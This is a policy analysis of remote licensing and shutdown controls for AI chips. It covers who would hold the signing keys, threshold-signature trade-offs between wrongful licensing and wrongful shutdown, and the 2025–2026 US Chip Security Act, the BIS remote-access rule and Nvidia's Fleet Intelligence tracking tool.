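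Even a single check can be intrusive. Liang and colleagues mention that an auditor could test a model on a particular document, because an unusually good prediction suggests that the document was in the training data. A regulator could use this test to look for stolen personal records, but a government could also use it to find out whether a newspaper's model had learned from a leaked state file, without seeing any of the newspaper's data. Baker and colleagues propose limiting checks to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which would protect most small users but not a large organisation that a government dislikes.

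### Secrecy and freedom from control

Even if good cryptography keeps a chip's work private, others may still be able to stop the work.

Petrie and his colleagues say a guarantee processor could be set up only to verify claims, or also to enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. They argue that devices that only verify would give states no new power of coercion. This is true only if the device can never stop the chip. But the same proposal suggests that chips might have to install a firmware update about every three months, and that the guarantee processor would block any chip that missed one. Requiring updates would keep owners from leaving old security flaws in place, but it would also let whoever signs the updates stop any chip by withholding its update.

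The agency in the earlier example could cut the newspaper group off from computing without seeing any of its work. Even if the best privacy technology available hid every article, source's name and question typed into the newspaper's AI system, the agency could still stop signing updates, and the chips would be idle within three months.

Conversely, a company with 100 ordinary H100s in a building where the state reads the data on every cable has almost no privacy, but nobody can switch its chips off through a licence.

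Designers can protect against both dangers if they treat them separately. In Petrie and his colleagues' design, a chip can destroy its own keys if somebody tampers with it, and optionally disable itself permanently. They keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Designers could protect owners further by letting a chip that misses an update keep working and lose only the ability to sign new claims, but this would make it harder to restrain owners who cheat openly.

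Zero-knowledge proofs would give the newspaper one advantage, because anyone can check them. It could publish proof that it had followed every rule, and a court could confirm this in seconds without learning what the newspaper was working on. But the chips respond only to a signed update, so they would stay off until the court forced the agency to sign one.

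## Who would hold the keys

Whether one agency can stop a newspaper group's chips depends on who keeps the signing key and how many people must approve its use. Engineers have mostly left these questions to others. Petrie, whose 2025 design spreads thousands of locks across a chip, treats the question of who authorises its use as out of scope and mentions only domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as options.

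### Five places to keep a key

The key could stay with the chipmaker, go to one government, or be held jointly by a group of states. It could also go into escrow, where outside agencies keep it and release it only under agreed conditions. In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a fifth arrangement, in which a few international bodies would sign one permission a week for every large AI chip in the world.

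| Arrangement | Who can misuse the key | Who can block its use | Who would notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Managers, an employee or hacker with access, or a government that can give the company orders | The company or its home government | The owner of a stopped chip, but perhaps nobody if the company quietly licenses a forbidden user |
| One government | Whoever runs the agency | That country's courts and legislature, if they are independent | The owner, and any auditors the law provides for |
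| Escrow with agencies | The agencies together, or an official who has received the released key | Any agency whose piece is needed | The agencies, but not necessarily the owner |
| Group of states | Enough states acting together | Enough states refusing | The owner, and states outside the coalition if they can see the records |
| One signature for all chips | Enough signers to stop everyone, though they can't single out one owner | Any signer, if all must sign | Everyone, within about a week |

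Leaving the key with the chipmaker would be the smallest change, since the company already signs its chips' firmware, but it would bring in commercial motives. Sastry and colleagues note that a chipmaker could use remote controls to enforce its own terms of service. They also advise against letting cloud companies decide who gets access, because those companies earn more by approving too freely. A chipmaker that loses orders when it refuses a licence has the same incentive, and it might be stricter with a customer designing a rival chip. The company's home government could still order it to sign or refuse, perhaps in secret. That government would then have much of a key holder's power without the procedures that bind a public agency.

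If one government holds the key, it matters which one. Suppose the chips belong to the company in Kuala Lumpur. If the United States holds the key, the company depends on an agency that Malaysian voters can't influence. If Malaysia holds it, Malaysian ministers can stop the chips but Washington can't, and American officials have less assurance that Malaysia will refuse to license diverted chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, considers licences from the government of the place where a chip is meant to run. They think these could help against malicious use, but would give that government substantially more power over individual users.

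Sastry and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a regulator renews a chip's authorisation and the chipmaker administers it. If both have to act, neither can license a chip alone, but either can stop a chip from running by not acting.

### Escrow and the Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, which Nvidia cites in its case against kill switches, was the US government's best-known attempt at escrow and was meant for encrypted telephones. Each chip had its own key, and the government split a copy of that key into two pieces, neither useful alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would keep one piece, and an office of the Treasury Department would keep the other. Investigators with legal authority to tap a phone could ask for both pieces and decrypt its calls.

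Two agencies had to cooperate, but both belonged to the executive branch, so the same president could replace the heads of both. The encryption method was secret, and only a few invited experts outside the government could examine it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could keep the strong encryption while defeating the part that let investigators in. The weakness was in how the chip protected the access information, not in the encryption itself. Few people outside the government bought the phones, and by about 1996 the government had given up on the scheme.

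Clipper failed before anyone could learn whether the agencies would have guarded the keys honestly, so it is weak evidence about escrow as a form of custody. It is better evidence of the risk of secret designs, because within about a year of the announcement an outsider found a flaw that the government had missed.

Escrow also suits AI chips badly because a chip may need a new licence every month, whereas investigators needed a phone's key only occasionally. Once the agencies have released a signing key, the recipient can sign any number of licences with it. To prevent this, the agencies would have to keep the key and sign each licence themselves, which would make them joint key holders.

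### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature lets several holders sign jointly without assembling the complete key. For example, if the secret key is the number 5 and any two of three holders should be able to use it, each holder can get one point on the line y = 5 + 3x. The heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 5. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. A curve that takes *k* points to determine would require *k* holders instead of two. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

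Each holder uses its share of the key to calculate a partial signature on the licence, and *k* partial signatures combine into the signature that the whole key would have produced. The holders never put their shares together. The chip checks the signature with a single public key.

The chip can't tell which key holders took part in signing, so a wrongful signature may not show who was responsible. Designers could instead make the chip check *k* separate signatures, which takes more work but leaves a record of who signed.

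A manufacturer that generates the key and hands out the shares could keep a copy. To prevent this, the holders can use cryptographic methods to create their shares jointly, so that the complete key never exists in one place. They can also transfer signing power to new holders without changing the public key in the chip, but if enough former holders kept their old shares, they could still sign.

Petrie recommends such a system mainly to prevent theft, while Sastry and colleagues want to stop any one party from approving a dangerous training run alone.

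### Refusing takes fewer holders than ordering

Requiring more signatures makes abuse harder, as its supporters usually argue, when the key holders must sign an order to shut chips down, but not when chips stop because the holders haven't signed.

Let *n* be the number of holders and *k* the number of signatures that the chip requires. A stop order needs *k* willing holders. Under shutdown by silence, the chip keeps running as long as *k* holders sign, so it stops when at most *k* − 1 of them do. The number of refusals that stops it is therefore

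*n* − (*k* − 1) = *n* − *k* + 1

If five of seven key holders must sign, five can order a chip to stop, but three can also stop it by withholding the signatures it needs to keep running. Raising the requirement from four signatures to five therefore makes a wrongful order harder but a wrongful refusal to sign more likely to succeed.

Some illustrative numbers show how large the difference can be. Assume that each of seven holders has a 20% chance of being captured, meaning that someone can make it sign or refuse at will, and that captures are independent. The chance that at least *m* of the seven are captured is the sum, for *j* from *m* to 7, of

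C(7, *j*) × 0.2^*j* × 0.8^(7 − *j*)

where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders from seven. Nobody has measured the 20%. It is an invented figure, and only the pattern matters.

| Signatures required | Chance of wrongful shutdown by command | Chance of wrongful shutdown by silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 79.0% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 7 | 14.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 14.8% |
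| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 79.0% |

The figures in the silence column are probably too low, because holders who have not been captured may still fail to sign if they fall ill, lose their equipment or run out of money. If each holder were also unable to sign at one renewal in twenty, the 14.8% would become 22.3%.

The two columns also show a conflict between the two ideas of success. Under most of the licensing designs, chips stop working unless they receive a license. If a license needs signatures from *k* of *n* keyholders, *k* captured holders can license a reckless project, and *n* − *k* + 1 can stop an innocent one by refusing to sign. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, which is eight here, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. Someone who mainly fears uncontrolled development would require five or six of the seven signatures, while someone who mainly fears durable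 control would settle for two or three.

Adding holders makes both kinds of abuse less likely. With 21 holders and 11 required signatures, either kind would require capturing 11 holders, and the chance of that falls to about 0.1%. This assumes that someone can find 21 independent holders.

### When the holders are friends

Suppose three of the seven holders always act together, because they are agencies of one government or close allies, and that there is a 20% chance of capturing all three at once. The other four are still independent. The protection fades quickly as the bloc grows:

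| Who is allied | Four signatures required, either method | Five required, by command | Five required, by silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.3% | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| Three holders | 11.9% | 3.6% | 22.2% |
| Four holders | 20.0% | 9.8% | 20.6% |
| All seven | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

If a scheme has seven key holders but requires only four signatures, a bloc of four can act without the other three. The scheme is then only as safe as giving the key to one holder.

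These figures may still make a bloc look safer than it is, since its members could agree to misuse the key without being captured. Holders who are independent in one dispute may also be allied in another. Seven democracies might be hard to corrupt together on behalf of one company, yet all refuse licences to a country they regard as an enemy. It would therefore be sensible to include some holders who would object to one another's most likely abuses. That probably means including rivals, though rivals are more likely to refuse out of spite.

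### What a group of states could agree on

Aarne and Petrie suggest different approval thresholds for different decisions. In their basic design, the chips' rules are part of the firmware, and every member of a small set of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, has to sign each change. Each version expires after a limited time, for example three months, but a majority can extend it if the approvers can't agree on a new one.

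If each of seven approvers had the same illustrative 20% chance of being captured, a wrongful rule change would require all seven to be captured, a chance of about 1 in 78,000. The chips would stop only if at least four approvers refused to extend, a chance of 3.3%. If extensions also needed unanimity, any one approver could stop the chips, and the chance that at least one was captured would be 79%.

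For licences, Aarne and Petrie mention the opposite extreme, where a signature from any one of several major states would be enough. An owner's chips would stop only if all of those states refused. The newspaper group could turn to a foreign government if its own refused, but so could a reckless laboratory, and each state could license its own secret programme. This arrangement would protect very well against durable control but very little against uncontrolled development by its own members.

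If every approver must agree to a new rule, Aarne and Petrie expect rules to be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. They also expect a larger group to decide more slowly, while AI changes fast. A small group would be quicker but would leave out most countries, so they propose that smaller states share one approver's seat.

A veto can also be useful in bargaining. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute. They don't expect blocs to do this regularly, but a state that had fallen behind could use the threat to persuade the leading states to slow down or share technology. Sastry and colleagues warn that spreading control stops anyone from acting alone but also gives enormous power to every party with a veto, and that veto holders have often blocked progress that most of them wanted.

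Key holders have to know something about a training run to vote on it, and the details may be trade secrets. If seven states each review an application, it can leak from any of them, unless the owner can prove the relevant facts without revealing the rest.

### One signature for every chip

Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) is named after a philosophy of favouring defensive technologies that don't concentrate power. He prefers to regulate AI through legal liability. If he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would support giving the world the ability to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to gain time to prepare.

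Each industrial-scale AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets the chip run only if it receives three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one body would have no military affiliation. The same signatures would work on every chip, so there would be no practical way to keep one running without permitting all the others.

The signers could still favour someone by sending the week's signatures privately to a few owners. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record kept by many computers. The signers would then have to publish the signatures, and anyone could copy them.

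This removes the power that the agency used against the newspaper group. To silence one organisation, a captured signer would have to stop nearly every large AI chip in the world, including its allies' chips, and everybody would know. Buterin also likes the scheme because it would be hard to exempt a country's own military, whereas shutdown laws tend to include such exemptions.

However, the scheme is very easy to block, because all three bodies must sign. If each has the illustrative 20% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 48.8%. A wrongful stop should be much less likely than that, because the captor would usually be hurting itself. But a government with few AI chips would lose little and might use the threat of a stop to extract concessions, and a government with a hidden stock of unlocked chips would gain from a stop. Buterin proposes random inspections,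 which would help if they reached such stocks.

The scheme would also be technically hard to implement. Chip owners could stockpile signatures, as they could undated licences, and keep their chips running after a pause began. Because all three bodies must sign, every chip would stop if any one of them lost its key without a backup.

The signers can't use an all-or-nothing control against one reckless company without stopping everyone else. They might hesitate until it was too late, or ignore violations that a targeted licence would have stopped. The scheme suits a general emergency far better than routine enforcement. Buterin himself calls it a stopgap, since he expects that what takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

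### The internet's root key

Much of the world already relies on one guarded key. When a computer looks up an internet address, it can check digital signatures on the answer, and those signatures trace back to a single key for the root, the top level of the naming system. ICANN, a nonprofit that coordinates internet names, has kept this key since 2010 in secure hardware at two sites in the United States.

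About every three months, ICANN's staff hold a ceremony at one of the sites to sign the material that computers will need for the following quarter. They need at least three of the site's seven volunteers, who come from the technical community in several countries and hold the physical keys to boxes containing the smart cards that activate the hardware. Recovering the backup requires five members of a separate group of seven. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies, publishes the scripts and recordings, and has auditors attend.

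The trouble so far has come from accidents. In February 2020 ICANN had to postpone a ceremony because the lock on a safe had failed. A few weeks later the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, although they lived in different countries and answered to no common authority. ICANN arranged for some of them to send in their keys and follow by video, and in April it signed enough material for nine months instead of three. Signing further ahead protects a scheme against an accident that affects all the keyholders at once, which their political independence can't do.

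ICANN's ceremonies are good evidence that an organisation can guard a key in public for many years, but weak evidence about AI chips, because misusing the root key would bring much less power. ICANN signs the same material for everybody, as in Buterin's scheme, so it can't use the ceremony to refuse one customer. Anyone who lost confidence in ICANN could also change the trusted key in their own software or turn the check off. In October 2018 network operators around the world moved to a new root key in roughly this way, a year later than planned because some weren't ready. Petrie's 2025 design permanently wires the key into the circuit, so an owner who distrusts the key holder can't replace it.

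### Logs, courts and exemptions

A public log could also help with targeted licences. The key holders could record each signature in it, with every entry containing a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry would visibly change all the later ones. If chips accepted only licences that came with proof of an entry, nobody could secretly license a forbidden project. To protect owners' privacy, the log could show fingerprints of the licences instead of their contents.

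A log that records only what people sign is much better at exposing a wrongful order than a wrongful refusal, because a key holder who stops a chip by not responding signs nothing. Chip owners could also publish dated requests in a log, so that everyone could see which ones went unanswered. That still wouldn't show why, and an owner with something to hide might prefer not to publish.

Open designs would address the problem that sank Clipper. Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4, open projects for secure hardware and software, as possible starting points. Publishing a design isn't enough, since experts have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in published encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival states justify every design choice to one another or, if that fails, put two security processors on each device, one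 from each bloc. The device would lock if the processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then use a back door to let a forbidden job through. As with signatures, though, one side could still block use, because a bloc that could make its own processor misbehave could stop the device.

An expiry date can protect either the keyholders or the chip's owner, depending on what happens when the date arrives. The time limit on Aarne and Petrie's firmware versions keeps the owner under the current rules. An expiry date on the control itself would free the chip unless the keyholders renewed their authority. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a chip set to unlock after 2.7 × 10¹⁷ cycles would do so after five years of running. By then newer chips would have overtaken it, so the loss of control might be acceptable. Stolen chips would also eventually unlock.

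Sastry and colleagues want legislation to limit which controls a regulator may use, what information it may ask for and whom it may regulate. They also propose public consultation, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors, advisory boards, public reports, court review, and a check at least once a year on whether the rules still make sense. These measures protect against ordinary abuses, but they depend on the courts and inspectors staying independent, so they are weakest against a government that has taken control of them.

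Courts also work slowly. Under shutdown by command, an owner who learns of a planned order can ask a judge to forbid it while the chips keep running. Under shutdown by silence, the owner has to get a judge to make someone sign before the allowance runs out, perhaps within a week. A court can do that with a single national agency. If the seven holders are in seven countries, a court can compel one of them, and the other six may ignore it. Spreading the key among states makes it harder to capture but puts it beyond the reach of any one country's courts.

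Exempting all but the largest users may be the most useful safeguard, because it protects people without relying on anyone to behave well. The revoked American executive order required reports on computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. With a limit near that, the newspaper group and the university would never need a licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could allow any computation once it confirmed that it was in a small enough cluster with a slow enough outside connection. They also suggest that certain jobs, such as running a model the authorities had once confirmed safe, could be permitted permanently.

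The exemption has to be built into the chip, because a key holder could withdraw one that was only a policy. The exemption would also become less safe over time. If developers learn to train a large model across groups of 5,000 chips, as Scher and Thiergart think possible, the limit would have to be lowered, and each reduction would put more ordinary users under the key holders' power.

### Who can change the firmware

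All of these safeguards are instructions that a chip follows, so whoever can change the instructions can remove the safeguards. In Petrie's 2024 licensing design, the public key for checking licences is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. The manufacturer could, by choice or on its government's orders, release a version with a different public key, and the seven licence holders would have no further say. A new version could also remove the exemption for small clusters.

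Using the same illustrative figures, suppose a command to stop a chip needs five of seven key holders, which leaves a 0.5% risk that enough of them are captured. Suppose also that the manufacturer has a 20% chance of capture and can change the firmware alone, and that owners have to install its updates. The chance that somebody can wrongfully stop the chips is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.995, or about 20%, so requiring five of seven holders adds almost no protection.

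Owners who can refuse an update have some protection, which compulsory updates take away. Compulsory updates are also a reason to doubt promises that a device will only be used for verification. If a country accepted the guarantee processor from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* for verification alone, a single update could turn it into an off-switch.

Designers could build the rules into the hardware so that no update can change them. A public key wired into the circuit can't be replaced, and the size limit for exempting small clusters could be made permanent too. But if thieves obtained the matching secret key, or the limit turned out to be wrong, nobody could repair the chips already sold.

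The people who sign updates to firmware that can stop a chip have to be at least as hard to capture as the people who sign licences. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a guarantee processor that accepts only updates approved by the appropriate parties. In Aarne and Petrie's design, those parties are the licence approvers, all of whom must sign. The same rule should cover every piece of firmware that can stop the chip. If the approvers control the guarantee processor but the manufacturer alone signs the code that starts the AI chip next to it, the manufacturer can still switch the chip off.

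The factory also needs watching, because workers there load the approvers' public keys during assembly. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test about one finished device in a thousand. If someone had put a different key into 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one 63% of the time. A saboteur who altered only 50 devices would escape detection about 95% of the time, and those 50 might be enough to steal a model but not to train a large one.

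Requiring unanimous approval of firmware has a serious drawback, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. A state that secretly finds a flaw that unlocks very large numbers of chips could exploit it and refuse to sign the update that would repair it, while every other state stays bound by the rules. Lowering the threshold for security repairs would create another problem. A chip can check an update's signatures but not its purpose, so any group that could push through an urgent repair could use the same procedure to push through a new rule.

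## US law and Nvidia's own tracking, 2025 to 2026

A common worry is that location checks will lead to remote disablement, because a government that finds a chip in the wrong country will want a way to stop it. The best test so far is the United States, where between May 2025 and December 2026 Congress worked on a law to track exported AI chips, BIS limited who could rent computing time on them, and Nvidia told some customers they would have to use its tracking software. None of these steps lets anyone switch a chip off, but one of the law's main supporters had wanted that ability from the beginning.

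### A plan that Congress split

In early May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, described a bill he was preparing. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), it would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips without a proper licence from starting up. Foster accepted that the licence check would be harder to build, but he wanted to start discussing both with chip makers.

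Congress took up the tracking but not the licence check. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate that month, and Foster co-sponsored the House version with Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the original bill would have made the Commerce Department require location verification within 180 days and then study further controls, which might include slowing chips down. Any control the department found appropriate could have become compulsory within two years.

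### What the act would require

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House's annual defence bill in June, contains the full text of a recent version. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that lawmakers circulated revised versions that month, so the final wording could differ.

The duties would apply when someone exports or re-exports an advanced AI chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. The 2025 bill identified the chips by two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Huizenga's text doesn't require Commerce to impose any duties on chips inside the United States, or on chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres.

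Each exported chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether somebody has illegally diverted it. That sounds like a device, but the accepted methods include some that don't touch the chip:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is allowed to keep the chips.
- Periodic declarations that every chip is accounted for. An American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable could make them, and an American company would have to show that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
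- Ping-based location verification.

Commerce would choose among the methods and could vary them by region and company. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could move the evidence before inspectors arrived. Rehman is a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, but the bill's wording supports the point. The shell company in Malaysia that fooled inspectors with its 2,400 chips could have passed a yearly audit and then had months to move them, whereas weekly pings would have gone unanswered within days.

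Commerce could also make companies tell BIS if a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or if there is evidence of tampering. The companies would first get a reasonable time to repair the fault. The 2025 bill had asked exporters to report only credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Under the newer wording, companies could have to report a chip behind a badly configured firewall even if nobody suspected its owner of anything.

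Huizenga's text would let the government learn much more than that. It allows Commerce to verify the ownership and location of exported chips itself, keep a record of every chip's location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide this information. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, describes a more private arrangement in which the data stays with companies unless they have a problem to report. Commerce could run the scheme that way, but the June text doesn't guarantee it.

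Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify an AI treaty. An inspector looking for uncontrolled development would want to know who has the chips. The same record would also help a government find out which foreign companies, universities or newspapers it could pressure.

### A clause that is weaker than a ban

The bill still includes the further controls. Within two years of the law taking effect, and every year for three years after that, Commerce would have to assess how to improve the mechanisms. The assessment would cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method the department considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. For each method, the department would have to estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, any new security flaws it might create, and what it would cost someone to defeat it on a large scale.

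Commerce could then make a method compulsory within two years of the assessment. If Congress passed the act at the end of 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027 and the first assessment by the end of 2028. Commerce could add requirements based on the first assessment until late 2030, and requirements based on the last assessment until late 2033.

The wording of the assessment seems broad enough to include a usage licence, which is a method of preventing unauthorised use. But the text also provides that nothing in it may be construed to "direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means a region lock.

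The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reads this clause as an explicit prohibition, but the wording is narrower. A law can leave an official free to do something it doesn't require, and the same list of clauses preserves the department's other export-control powers. If the drafters had wanted a firm ban, they could have written that the Secretary may not require a kill switch. A chip company could still argue in court that Congress plainly didn't intend Commerce to impose kill switches, and it might win. The protection against compulsory changes to hardware has the same weakness.

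The bill has nonetheless become milder with each version:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms due | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| How far the duty goes | Location verification | As far as practicable | As far as Commerce's own recommendations support |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory | Compulsory | Only if Commerce decides to require them |
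| First study of further controls | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Further controls that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The list of methods grew in the same period. The *Chip Security Act*, as Rep. Huizenga introduced it in the House, did not specify a method (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025). A later draft on the House Rules Committee's website added audits and company certifications. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, which seems likely because the changes closely match the industry's earlier complaints.

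### What the chip industry objected to

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. CSIS had collected more detailed objections from the bill's critics in 2025. They said six months was far too short because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. They also said that having chips report to an outside server gives attackers another way in, and that the worldwide network of trusted servers didn't exist.

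Cost is one of the weaker objections. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is $25,000 per server each year, about four times the highest running cost that IAPS estimated. Even at that rate, the first-year total would be under $14 million, while designing a single leading chip costs over $500 million.

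CSIS thinks the companies worry more about trust, because foreign customers may start to see American chips as tools of American regulation. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by the Hindustan Times, that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals. This objection is harder to answer because it depends on how buyers react, so better technology would not remove it.

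The June text addresses several of the practical complaints. It allows a year instead of six months, doesn't require Commerce to mandate new hardware for location checks, and lets data centres without an internet connection use audits. Commerce can also waive the requirements if it concludes, among other things, that they unduly burden American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

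Trade groups had also asked for validation of the technology "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a trap, since nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. The trade groups could reply that a large voluntary trial would help, and Nvidia's software is now close to such a trial.

Foster says Nvidia's technical staff never shared the association's doubts. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that of course they could implement the anti-smuggling measures. Infobae, which reported the interview, adds that by Foster's account the representatives put nothing in writing, and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

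Foster sponsors the bill and is describing a private conversation, so his word alone is weak evidence. But Nvidia had already said publicly that location verification software was "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Nvidia later released software that could identify which country a chip was in. The claim that Nvidia can build location checks is therefore credible. Foster doesn't say whether the checks would catch a smuggler who tampers with the chip.

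### The road to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly law on military spending that Congress almost always passes.

In July the leaders of the Senate's defence bill planned to put the act into their package of agreed changes, along with two other bills on chip exports to China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office. The defence bill was stuck because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the cost. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only got through the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense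 Authorization*).

Two events in November made the export bills more urgent. On 3 November Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against the AI industry, won majorities in both houses. Around the same time, a crisis broke out over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore. Commerce had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him eleven days later after President Trump lobbied the directors.

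Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final law, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Speaker Mike Johnson also supported adding chip restrictions. Foster told MIT Technology Review that the scandal had increased his colleagues' support. The scandal doesn't explain the act's contents, however, because the committee had unanimously approved the act seven months earlier and it was already in the Senate's bill.

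On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day he opened a hearing with Huang by asking whether chip companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight", according to the transcript published by Hendrix (2026). Huang conceded that computers with Nvidia chips had reached China illegally. He blamed a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In October the company was still calling the diversion insignificant.

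The act was not yet law at the time of the hearing, and the Trump administration had commented on the related bills without endorsing them. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safety, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%. This is an advocate's guess and doesn't identify which measures would pass. If the act is left out of the defence bill and doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

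The Megaspeed case also shows a risk in leaving so much to Commerce. Nvidia says it stopped new shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Commerce did not add the company to its Entity List, which bars exporters from supplying listed foreign organisations without a licence, until 23 November 2026, about 17 months later. Lawmakers of both parties have criticised how the administration polices chip sales. Yet under the June text, the same department would decide which methods to accept, whether companies must report failures and whether to keep a record. Depending on the secretary, the act could become a yearly form or be used to build a detailed map of the world's AI chips.

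### A rule about renting

BIS acted faster than Congress, issuing an interim rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. The rule deals with rented computing, which location checks can't detect.

Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries that can't buy the chips, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. They also need one for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). These are ordinary export licences, which the government gives the seller before shipment and the chip doesn't check.

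If the company in Kuala Lumpur wanted another 100 chips, its supplier would now have to apply for a licence even if every customer was Malaysian. An American server company with a regional office in Malaysia told Martin that customers who had passed the usual background checks faced new compliance requirements. Its sales chief was willing to accept them if they got chips to the right people, but he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

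Under the rule, officials want to know who uses a chip as well as where it is. The rule doesn't rely on any built-in control. A cloud company that rents to a barred customer may not get its next shipment, but the chips it already has will keep working. The rule might still increase demand for monitoring, because a cloud company that wants a licence must show who its customers are, which a location check can't do.

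### Nvidia makes its tool compulsory

When Foster announced his plan in May 2025, Nvidia was saying publicly that it couldn't track its products after selling them. In August it published its case against kill switches. In December it presented Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could identify which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling. Using it was largely optional at this stage.

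Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to meet House committees behind closed doors, it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also said that it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the overhaul was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

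The tool is a small open-source program on each server. It can read data about the chips but cannot change anything, and it sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Some coverage, including Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026), misleadingly presents the tool as tracking built into the hardware.

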